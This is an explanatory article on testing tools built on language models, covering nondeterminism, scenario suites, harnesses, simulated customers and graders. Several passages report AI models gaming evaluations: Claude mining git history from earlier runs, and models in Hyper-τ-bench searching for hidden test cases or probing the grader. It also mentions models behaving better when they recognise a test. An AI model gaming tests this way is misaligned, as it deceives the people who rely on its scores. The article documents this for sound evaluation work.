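# Testing tools built on language models: scenario suites, regression suites and paraphrase tests

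## Why do ordinary unit tests fail on a tool built on a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. An LLM-driven tool is software whose behaviour depends on text that such a model produces. One example is a help-desk assistant that answers customers' questions. Another is an agent, a tool in which the model also chooses actions (look up an order, run a search, edit a file) and ordinary code carries them out. Developers steer the model with fixed instructions, called the developer's prompt, which the tool sends to the model together with whatever the user types.

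Ordinary unit tests rest on two assumptions: that a program returns the same output whenever it gets the same input, and that somebody can write down the right output in advance. Neither holds for tools built on a language model, so many developers have moved towards tests that put the tool in a realistic situation and check properties of the result. They repeat each test several times, reword the request, and keep failures as cases to try again later.

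### Tests for ordinary programs

A unit test exercises one small piece of a program by itself. Suppose an online shop's function takes a delivery date and today's date and returns whether the customer can still send the goods back. One test might call the function with dates 20 days apart and require the answer "yes"; another might use 31 days and require "no". The line that states the requirement, called an assertion, compares the expected result with the real one and stops the test with an error if they differ. Nobody has to read the output, so a computer can check thousands of assertions.

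Teams keep these tests and rerun them after a change to check whether something that used to work has stopped working. A test used this way is called a regression test, and the loss it looks for is a regression. As *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) points out, the aim is often to make sure that a fixed bug does not come back. In many companies the tests start automatically whenever a developer changes the code, and one failed assertion blocks the release.

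All of this depends on a failure meaning that somebody broke something. A flaky test can pass and then fail with no change to the program, typically because the result depends on the clock, the network or which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Developers learn to distrust such a test, and then they miss it when it fails because of a real bug. They usually fix a flaky test by removing the source of chance, for instance by giving the function a fixed date instead of letting it read the clock.

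### How a language model produces text

Much of the randomness in a tool built on a language model comes from how the model generates text. *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), explains the mechanism. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed, usually at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model scores every token in the vocabulary on how well that token would follow the text so far. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

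```
probability of token i = exp(score_i / T) / (sum of exp(score_j / T) over all tokens j)
```

The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer can sometimes choose. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the tokens with the highest scores. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support agent with four possible next steps, which they treat as single tokens to keep the arithmetic short. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give the following probabilities.

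| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to a person | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Separate software, called the decoder, picks the token. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one. More often it samples, using a pseudo-random number to pick a token so that each token's chance of being chosen equals its probability. A run is one attempt by the tool at one task. At temperature 1, given the same input each time, this agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and flatly denies the request in about 2.

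The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next set of scores, so one different token can change everything after it. In a chat this may only change the wording, but in an agent even a very small difference in text can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that filters for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another.

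Pseudo-random numbers come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. With the same seed, model, input text and arithmetic, a sampling decoder produces the same reply every time. Those conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory.

### An equality test on a refund assistant

Here is a unit test, in the programming language Python, for an assistant that answers questions about refunds.

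```python
def test_return_window():
    reply = assistant.ask("Can I return shoes after 20 days?")
    assert reply == "Yes. You can return shoes within 30 days of delivery."
```

The last line passes only if the reply matches the expected sentence character for character. The developer probably copied that sentence from a run that went well. On the next run the assistant may answer "Yes, you can, our return window is 30 days", and the test fails even though this answer serves the customer just as well. Longer replies fail more often. Suppose the model has a 97% chance of producing the expected token at every position. A 20-token reply then matches in full about 54% of the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54), and a 200-token reply matches about twice in a thousand runs.

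Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, compare such tests to flaky ones, because they pass in one run and fail in another with no change to the system. But a flaky test in ordinary software usually fails even though the program works, whereas the refund assistant really does behave differently from run to run, for customers as well as testers. Removing the randomness from the test may therefore hide variation that the testers needed to see.

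### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

The first fix most developers think of is setting the temperature to zero. Taken literally, this would mean dividing by zero, so the software switches to greedy decoding or something close to it. This removes the random draw, but replies can still differ because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store floating-point numbers, the kind a language model works with, to a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A language model computes each score through very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order gives a slightly different score.

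Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He in September 2025, argues that the longtime standard explanation for varying results misses the main cause. According to that explanation, graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, so the totals vary. But the routines that a model normally uses to produce text do their additions in a fixed order, provided the inputs have the same shape. He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result each time, down to the last bit.

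A server that runs a model for many users groups their requests into batches and computes each batch together. In a large batch, each processor core has its own sum to compute. If the batch is too small to keep every core busy, the routine splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and gives slightly different token scores. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a tester can't see or control. Usually the difference has no effect, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can reverse their order, and two replies to the same prompt then differ from that token on.

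He measured how often this happens with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). At temperature zero, 1,000 requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in the other 8, both of which are true. An equality test against any one of these replies would have failed more than nine times out of ten.

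This result came from one prompt and one model, with long replies, and a one-word answer has far fewer chances to diverge. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs also changes replies under greedy decoding. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so an early rounding difference can affect many later steps. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the same small computational effects shift the probabilities themselves. These effects therefore matter at ordinary temperatures too, where people tend to attribute all variation to sampling.

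Thinking Machines Lab also published batch-invariant routines that fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. But the routines slow the model down. In a separate trial with a smaller model on one GPU, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

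The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the routines within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%. vLLM, a similar program, also has a batch-invariant mode. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, as of late November 2026, the mode is still in beta and users have to switch it on. It works on certain families of hardware, and the developers have verified it only for a list of models. With a fixed seed, it makes sampled replies repeatable as well as greedy ones.

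Routines that make output deterministic are too slow for everyday service. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a server that produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests. When one request that needed determinism joined them, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. The paper proposes generating all text with the fast routines, then checking only the requests that need determinism and redoing the parts that fail. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to keep their shape constant, because most standard routines already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch if the shape doesn't change.

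So at the end of 2026 a team can get identical replies if it runs an open-weight model on its own supported hardware and accepts the slowdown, which may be acceptable on a test server. A team that pays to use a company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, depends on what the company offers. Some companies have withdrawn even the temperature setting. Anthropic used to warn in its API reference that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Later, it made Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list the same setting among the things that can break when a developer moves from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. OpenAI introduced a similar restriction with its GPT-5 models. According to an error message that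 a developer quotes in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, only the default value of 1 is allowed.

Even if the model's text were repeatable, an agent's environment would still change. Its database gains rows, web pages change, services time out and the date moves on. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent these changes, and Hydari and Iqbal advise testers to freeze the environment separately, with snapshots or recorded results.

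### Many answers are right

If the refund assistant always returned the same sentence to the same question, the equality test would pass every time, but it would still be a poor test. The expected sentence is only one of many acceptable answers, and any harmless edit to the developer's prompt may replace it with another.

In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right or wrong. The oracle for the date function is trivial, but one for a conversation is hard to write. Huo and colleagues describe correctness here as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of replies counts as right, and the range may depend on who is asking. For example, a product manager and an engineer can ask an agent the same question and need different answers.

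A developer can loosen the assertion, for example by checking only that the reply contains "30 days". The test then accepts the harmless rewordings, but it also accepts "No. The limit of 30 days applies only to electronics", which contradicts the policy. And it rejects "Yes, you have until 14 March", which may be the most useful reply. Requiring more phrases makes the test reject more good replies, while accepting more alternatives makes it pass more bad ones. This happens because the assertion matches characters, but the developer needs to check what the reply means. A strict check is still appropriate when the requirement concerns form, such as a valid order number or a reply in a fixed data format.

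### Small changes of wording

Testing ordinary code always means generalizing from a few inputs to many, and a few well-chosen inputs can represent the rest. A developer who tests the return-window function at 20 days doesn't need to test it at 19 or 21, because the code contains a single comparison with 30 and all three values take the same path.

A language model can pass a unit test on one phrasing of a request and fail on another. "Can I return shoes after 20 days?" and "bought some shoes 3 weeks ago, can they go back" ask nearly the same thing, but they reach the model as different tokens and lead to different scores. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that subtle variations in a prompt can reverse a model's answer, even when the model is highly confident. Other research examines how large such effects usually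 are. A pass on one phrasing is therefore evidence about that phrasing, and the developer has to test others to find out how far the result extends.

The developer's wording also matters because the developer's prompt precedes every request. A sentence added to fix an answer about shoes can therefore change answers about gift cards. In conventional code, a programmer can often confine a change to one function and rerun the tests that touch it, but nobody can identify the part of a prompt that affects only gift cards. Dobslaw and colleagues describe the prompt as both an input and something that modifies the program's behaviour, and conclude that a tester who changes it has, in effect, a new system to test.

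### The model can change while the code stays the same

Teams normally run regression tests after they change the code, and they know when they have changed it. But most makers of LLM-driven tools rent the model from another company, which can replace it without changing its name. Ma and colleagues note that OpenAI had updated its model gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023 without the change being visible to developers who used it. A tool's replies can therefore change even when its code and prompt have not, and a pipeline that runs tests only when the code changes will not detect this.

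Other changes come with notice and a deadline. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which gave developers two months to move to another model and test their prompts on it. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids both problems, but it has to operate the servers.

### What ordinary tests can still check

Much of an LLM-driven tool is conventional software. In the refund assistant, code assembles the text for the model, a parser turns the model's reply into an action, wrappers connect to the order database and the payment system, and permission checks control who can do what. These parts have definite inputs and outputs, so ordinary unit tests still work on them. A tester can give the parser a tool call with a missing bracket and assert that it requests a retry, or check that one customer can't read another's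 stored conversations. The permission checks are the parts most worth testing. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that code validate each action and its details before carrying it out, and such a rule ("no refund above 500 without a person's approval") protects the shop whatever the model writes.

To test how the parts work together, developers replace the model with a mock, an object that accepts the same calls as the model but returns replies they wrote beforehand.

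```python
def test_large_refund_goes_to_a_person():
    model = ScriptedModel([call("issue_refund", order="A173", amount=900)])
    result = Assistant(model).handle("I want my money back for order A173")
    assert result.escalated and not result.refund_issued
```

This test is fast, costs nothing in model fees and gives the same result every time. It can also give the code a reply that the real model might write only once in ten thousand runs. Instead of inventing replies, a tester can record real ones and play them back. This is especially useful after an incident, when the team wants to reproduce the failure and check the fix. Replay requires a record of the exact text the model received, the settings and the results of each tool call. Huo and colleagues find that current testing frameworks give limited help with controlling or replaying these.

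*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, gives the fullest account of this approach. Structural testing examines a tool's inner workings, while acceptance testing judges the whole tool from the user's side. The method records each step of a conversation, including every call to the model and to a tool, in traces. A full record of a run is also called a transcript. The assertions then check the record, not the wording of the reply.

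One of their test cases concerns an assistant for drivers. The user gives a name and a new phone number and asks for an update. The test checks that the agent looked up the customer and then called the update tool with the new number. Because it checks the action, a developer can translate the user's message into German or Chinese without changing the assertions. Another test scripts the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle check, then uses the real model when the driver asks for winter tyres. It checks that the agent listed the free appointments and booked one for the right reason. In other tests, the researchers mock the tools instead of the model. For an agent that investigates faults in cloud services, they plant a fault in the tools' replies and check whether the agent names it.

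The tests form a pyramid, a familiar scheme in software engineering. Many cheap unit tests of single components make up the bottom layer. Integration tests in the middle check how components interact, often with a scripted model, and a small number of acceptance tests at the top check the complete tool. Each layer runs only if the one below has passed, so a broken database connection stops the process before anyone pays for a long conversation with a real model.

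The scheme is sensible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found causes of failure faster and could test more often, but say that measuring the benefit would take a large study comparing teams with and without such tests. They also report that the driver assistant's tests exercise 96% of its code. That figure measures coverage of the statements and branches in the Python code around the model, where the tests missed one of 136 statements, and not how much of the model's behaviour has been examined. When a test uses a real model, as the phone-number and winter-tyre tests do, checking the tool call keeps differences in phrasing from affecting the result. But the model may still call the wrong tool in one run out of twenty, and a single passing run will not reveal that.

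Tests that use a scripted model cannot show how the real model will behave. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test which mocks every interacting component provides little insight into how the components interact, and that structural tests cannot detect a feature nobody built. A script fixes the model's replies in advance, although they are the most uncertain part of the tool. The test of the large refund shows what the code does if the model requests a payout of 900, but not how often the model will request one or whether it would have interpreted the customer's message correctly. Recorded replies have the same limitation, and they also go out of date because they capture the behaviour of one model under one version of the prompt. A developer could delete the entire developer's prompt from the refund assistant, and every test that uses a scripted model and checks only the resulting actions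 would still pass.

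## What does a scenario contain, and how does a harness run it?

To find out what the real model does with the developer's prompt, testers have to run the two together. A test of this kind is called a scenario, and it contains a starting state, a request from a user, and stated criteria for success. A careful author adds a reference solution, which is one known way of meeting the criteria. A suite is a collection of scenarios run together, and the program that runs them is a harness. Terms vary, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for a scenario and "trial" for a run.

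### A refund scenario in full

The following scenario is an illustration, invented for the refund assistant. The shop now counts its 30 days from the date of purchase.

```
SCENARIO  refund-inside-window   (illustration)

Starting state
  today's date    14 March 2026
  shop's rules    refunds within 30 days of purchase;
                  a person must approve any refund above 500
  customer        Dana Reyes, logged in
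  orders          B208: running shoes, 80.00, bought 22 February 2026
  refunds         none

Request
  "Hi, the shoes I bought don't fit. I'd like my money back."

Success criteria
  1. The database holds one new refund of 80.00 for order B208.
  2. Nothing else in the database has changed.
  3. The reply tells the customer about the refund and
     does not contradict the shop's rules.

Reference solution
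  look up Dana's orders; find B208, bought 20 days ago;
  issue a refund of 80.00; reply "I've refunded 80.00 for your shoes."
```

The date belongs in the starting state because the right answer depends on it. If the assistant could read the real calendar, this scenario would start failing on 25 March even if the tool hadn't changed.

The first two criteria concern the database because an assistant can announce a refund without making one. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists. A grader is whatever decides whether a run succeeded. Ordinary code can grade the first two criteria, but the third requires a person or a model to read the reply.

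The reference solution shows that the scenario is solvable and that the graders accept a correct result. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, automated this check for a public suite of customer-service scenarios. They built each telephone-support scenario from three kinds of function. A setup function creates a fault, such as by switching on airplane mode on a simulated phone. A solution function repairs the fault, and an assertion function checks that the phone has service again. Their program applies the setup and the solution, then confirms that the assertions hold. It also confirms that they don't all hold before the last repair, which rules out scenarios that a tool could pass by doing nothing. Combining 15 groups of small faults produced 2,285 scenarios, from which they picked 114.

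Scenarios that people write by hand contain more mistakes. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the same family of scenarios into Japanese for *J-tau* and found that about 10% of the airline and retail ones were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't settle which of several payment cards to use, so the agent passed only if it guessed the card in the reference solution. Dana's scenario would have the same fault if Dana had bought two pairs of shoes. On the six airline scenarios they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5 of 18 runs before the repairs and 14 of 18 after, although the scenarios had also been translated.

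Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any run, and that the description should mention everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite for agents that work at a command line, found a scenario that required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the grader checked only one location. When a strong model fails a scenario in all of many runs, Anthropic considers the scenario more likely to be broken than the model to be incapable. Criteria can also be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking scenario from τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the scenario's author had planned.

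### One cycle of the harness

The core of a harness fits in a few lines.

```python
for scenario in suite:
    for attempt in range(5):
        world = fresh_copy(scenario.starting_state)
        transcript = run(assistant, scenario.request, world)
        save(transcript, world)
        results.add(scenario, grade(scenario.criteria, transcript, world))
compare(pass_rates(results), baseline)
```

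The harness first loads the scenarios and records which version of the tool it will test. Dobslaw and colleagues treat a version as a particular combination of component (such as a prompt or an agent), model and settings. If any of these goes unrecorded, nobody can later explain why the results changed.

For each run, the harness makes a new copy of the order database, adds Dana's order and sets the clock to 14 March. It then passes on the request and lets the assistant work until it replies or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The assistant should be as close as possible to the one customers use, but the payment system is a stand-in that records refunds without moving money. Afterwards the harness saves the transcript and the final state of the database. The team can then read the failures, correct a faulty grader and apply the corrected version to old runs without paying for new ones.

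Grading gives one verdict per run, and the harness combines these into a pass rate, the share of runs that succeed. Dobslaw and colleagues argue that the rule for combining verdicts should depend on the requirement. If a reply must follow a fixed data format, one violation in any run should fail the scenario, but it may be enough for replies to be polite in most runs. The second criterion in Dana's scenario needs the strict rule, because a shop can't accept an assistant that alters a stranger's order in one run out of five.

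Finally, the harness compares the pass rates with a baseline, the recorded results of an earlier version. If Dana got the refund in all five runs last week and in three of five today, something may have broken, but five runs are too few to rule out chance.

A mistake in the harness can distort all of these figures. Yano and colleagues found one in the software for the original English scenarios, which treated an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical fault. The software retried the run up to three times and left it out of the total if the fault persisted. Half of the 150 airline runs by a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended in empty replies, yet its score was 93.3%. Counting those runs as failures lowered the score to 28.7%. Strong models seldom produce empty replies, so their scores hardly changed, and the error was easy to miss from the top of the table alone. The Japanese version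 counts a fault by the agent as a failure and discards a run only when the simulated customer is at fault.

### Why each run needs a clean start

Suppose the harness reused one database for all five runs. In the first run, the assistant would refund order B208. In each of the other four, it would find that refund, correctly decline to pay twice, and fail the first criterion. The pass rate would be 20%, even though the assistant made no mistakes.

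Leftovers can also raise a score. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history from previous runs. Git keeps earlier versions of a project's files, so Claude could look up what had been done in an earlier run, and its scores on those tasks partly measured how well it could find old work.

Runs on a shared machine may not be independent, although calculations of how many runs are needed for a verdict usually assume that they are. If four runs fail because the server ran out of memory, the report shows four failures, but they have a single cause and the team has learned nothing about the assistant.

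The tool also must not have access to the grader. In *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, a 2026 test from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, models have to build such an agent. The models tried to cheat at least once in 17% to 42% of runs, depending on the configuration, for instance by searching their workspace for the hidden test cases or probing the grading mechanism. None of the attempts succeeded.

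### When a second model plays the customer

A careful assistant could fail Dana's scenario by first asking whether Dana would prefer an exchange, because the run would end with the question unanswered and no refund issued. A reply written in advance may not fit the question, so many harnesses have another model play the customer, following instructions that the assistant can't see. Dana's instructions might read: "You want your money back and not an exchange. Confirm if asked. Give the order number only if asked."

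*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) made this design popular. The agent receives rules and tools for an airline or a shop, talks to the simulated customer, and passes if the database ends in the right state. The harness samples the customer's messages at temperature 1.0, so the same scenario unfolds differently each time. *τ²-bench* (June 2025) gave the customer tools too, so an agent handling a telephone fault has to talk the customer through the repair.

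The current version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, came out in March 2026. It adds spoken conversations and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and it corrects many of the older scenarios. The text version has 375 scenarios in four domains, according to Sierra's *tau3-bench* listing. Barres reported that the best score on the banking scenarios rose from 25.5% at release to 37.4% in May. Some of the older domains now leave little room for improvement for the strongest models. For example, Claude Fable 5 passed 99.4% of the telephone-support runs in the Japanese version.

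Hyper-τ-bench, from September 2026, also simulates the business that commissions the agent. Claude Opus 5 working alone built agents that passed 23.9% of the hidden scenarios, while a model of the same class working with an experienced engineer reached 82.2%. One reason for the gap is that the models asked the simulated client at most four questions, even when 20 or more of the requirements were known only to the client. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the accompanying paper, notes that real clients, unlike the simulated one, disagree with one another and change their minds.

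A simulated customer adds its own variation and makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues read 200 conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telephone ones. Most were harmless, but some made the scenario impossible to pass, for instance because the customer asked for something that contradicted the goal. This happened in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telephone ones. They attribute the lower telephone figures to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report. Better models haven't removed the problem. In the Japanese retail scenarios, the model GLM-5.2 failed 63 runs as the agent, and a model judge (a language model used as a grader) attributed 36 of the failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent.

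The score also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgrades its simulated customer and its assistant together can't tell which change improved the score, so the baseline should include the customer's model and instructions.

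Simulated customers also behave differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench scenarios and compared them with 31 models. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, while GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% and was polite in 49%. The models also tended to supply names and order numbers before anyone asked. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Instructing a model to imitate people more closely made some of its habits more like theirs but made the overall match worse.

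Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated runs underestimated the agent's success with people in the hardest scenarios and overestimated it in easier ones. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants in scenarios where it had failed all five simulated runs, and with 39.0% in scenarios where its simulated success rate was 60%. Selection probably explains part of this, because an agent tends to do better on any further attempt at scenarios picked for five failures in a row. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customers predicted the second group's results less accurately.

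An over-polite simulated customer does limited harm to a comparison between two versions of a tool, as long as the customer stays the same for both. But the comparison can miss a change that matters only to vague or impatient customers, and the pass rate is weak evidence of how real customers would fare. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of scenarios to see whether the conclusions hold.

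### Scenarios that look for a habit

Developers also want to know about habits that leave no trace in a database, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Petri, a free program that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for such habits. A researcher writes a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then invents a user, writes a system prompt (the instructions a developer would normally supply) and starts a conversation with the model under test. The auditor can also make up tools and their results, and roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model then scores each transcript for sycophancy, deception and other concerning behaviour.

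Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists over 170 ready-made seeds, including one called manic_episode_sycophancy. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the invented situations more realistic. Bloom, a related Anthropic program, takes a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios meant to elicit it, and measures how often and how strongly it appears.

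This freedom lets an auditor find problems that nobody thought to write down. But two runs from the same seed can produce quite different conversations, and there is no reference solution to compare them with. Dana's fixed scenario is better for detecting that a refund which worked last week now fails.

### Deriving cases from behaviours and rules

Testing language software one behaviour at a time goes back to CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Researchers then usually judged a model by its average accuracy on a large set of examples, which can hide a complete failure on, say, negation. CheckList is a grid. The rows list abilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns list three types of test:

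- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. A program that labels reviews as positive or negative should label "I didn't enjoy the flight" negative.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city in the review, and requires the same label. Tests that reword a request belong to this type.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "The crew were rude" must not make the label more positive.

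The last two types only require knowing how two answers should relate, not the right answer for each input. Dana's scenario is a minimum functionality test. Moving the purchase date back by a month turns it into a directional one, because an older purchase should never make a refund more likely. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

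CheckList relies on people to think of the behaviours to test. If a tool has a developer's prompt, the prompt already contains many of them, and *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to extract them. Its main example is a prompt for identifying the part of speech of a word in a given sentence, with the instruction to return only the tag. GPT-5 first describes what counts as valid input. It then lists rules that every output must obey, such as "only the tag, with no other text", and inverts each rule, so this one becomes "the tag together with its full name". For each rule and inverted rule, it writes valid inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a sentence with the word "play", which can take several tags. PromptPex runs these inputs on the models under test, and a model judge decides whether each output complies with the prompt.

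Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models, and compared it with asking GPT-5 for good tests. PromptPex's inputs produced more rule-breaking outputs on all four models. Inputs from inverted rules did better than those from the original rules, with the largest gain on gpt-oss, the strongest of the four. About 89% of the extracted rules were in the prompts. Many of the others filled a gap that the prompt's author had left, so the list of rules is useful to read before running any tests.

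These results are limited because the researchers ran each test only once per model and counted more failures as better. That measure favors odd inputs as well as revealing ones, and some of their inputs contain invented words such as "zxylophone". The judge receives the prompt and the output but not the input, so it can detect an unwanted explanation but not a wrong tag. PromptPex also excludes conversations and any rule that links the output to the input. The shop's 30-day limit is such a rule, so PromptPex wouldn't test the most important sentence in the refund assistant's prompt. A developer can still apply the idea by hand, by imagining how the assistant might break the rule and writing cases near the limit, with purchases 30 and 31 days old.

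### Testing when the tool should hold back

Dana is entitled to a refund. If every customer in the suite were entitled to one, an assistant that refunded everybody would score 100%, and a developer adjusting the prompt to raise the score could end up with that assistant. A balanced suite therefore also contains scenarios in which the right action is to do nothing or something else. The next examples each change one fact in Dana's scenario.

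| What changes | Right outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original scenario) | Refund of 80.00 |
| Dana bought the shoes 45 days ago | No refund, and an explanation of the rule |
| Dana only asks how long returns are possible | An answer, and no refund |
| The order cost 900 | No refund yet; the assistant passes the case to a person |

An assistant that always pays passes only the original scenario. An assistant that always refuses and cites the 30-day limit passes two of the four scenarios (the late request and the question about returns).

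Anthropic ran into this problem when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai. The model had to search for current information, such as the weather, but answer from what it already knew when someone asked "who founded Apple?". Tests of the first kind alone would have favoured a model that searches for almost everything. The team wrote both kinds and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and tests to get the balance right. Reporting the two pass rates separately helps, because an assistant that never refuses anybody still averages 90% on a suite with nine eligible customers for every ineligible one.

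## How can a test judge an answer that has no single correct form?

The third success criterion in Dana's refund scenario is that the reply tells Dana about the refund without contradicting the shop's rules. Many different replies would meet it, so testers have to judge a reply without a single expected output to compare it with. They call this the oracle problem. It also arises in software older than language models, such as weather simulations, where nobody knows the correct output in advance. Metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, solve part of the problem. For the rest, testers look for properties that every good answer shares and choose graders that can check for them.

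### Five graders for one refund

Exact match is the strictest grader. It would reject nearly every good reply to Dana, but it suits a value with only one correct form, such as the order number B208 in the refund record.

A pattern check searches the text for certain words or numbers, and a schema check tests whether structured data has the right fields and types. In Dana's scenario, a schema could require every call to the refund tool to contain an order number and a positive amount. That catches a missing amount, but it accepts a refund of 8,000.00 for somebody else's order, because the call has the right form. Similarly, a pattern that looks for "refund" and "80.00" accepts the refusal "I can't refund the 80.00".

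A check of the final state compares the database before and after the run. It catches an assistant that announces a refund without issuing one, and the wording of the reply doesn't affect the result. But it misses anything that doesn't change the database. The assistant could issue the right refund, then promise Dana a second one or read out another customer's address, and still pass.

To catch those mistakes, a model or a person has to read the reply. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a model judge can apply it to the transcript. Dana's rubric might require that the reply mention the refund, give the right amount and promise nothing the rules forbid. A judge can accept "the money's on its way back to you", which the pattern check rejects. But a judge costs more than code, can give different verdicts on the same reply, and makes mistakes of its own.

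Human reviewers can also notice problems that nobody thought to put in the rubric, but they are slow and expensive, and they miss things too. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 online workers each read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and say whether it contained an error. The workers flagged 69% of the explanations with a planted contradiction but only 39% of those with a missing step, and they flagged 16% of the sound ones. They caught fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident. Models given the same task were also worse at spotting missing steps than other errors. Trained staff checking refund replies may well do better, but the omission of an important condition is still easy to miss, so a rubric should list what a good reply has to mention.

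Anthropic advises using code wherever possible, model judges where necessary, and people mainly to validate the other graders. A scenario can require every grader to pass, or it can require their weighted scores to add up to a set threshold. Dana's scenario should require every grader to pass, because a polite reply doesn't make up for a missing refund. It still helps to record partial success, because an assistant that finds the order but fails to issue the refund needs a different fix from one that never finds the order.

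Each of these graders judges one run. Dobslaw and colleagues call such a grader an atomic oracle, and a rule that combines the verdicts from several runs an aggregated oracle. In 2025 they found that three popular open-source testing frameworks (Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard) treated repeated runs of the same input as separate results, so teams had to write the combining rule themselves.

### Checking the result or the steps

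The reference solution for Dana's scenario looks up the orders, finds B208 and issues the refund. A test that required exactly those tool calls in that order would reject an assistant that read the refund rules first or searched by product name, even though Dana would get the same refund. Anthropic found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. It recommends grading what the agent produced.

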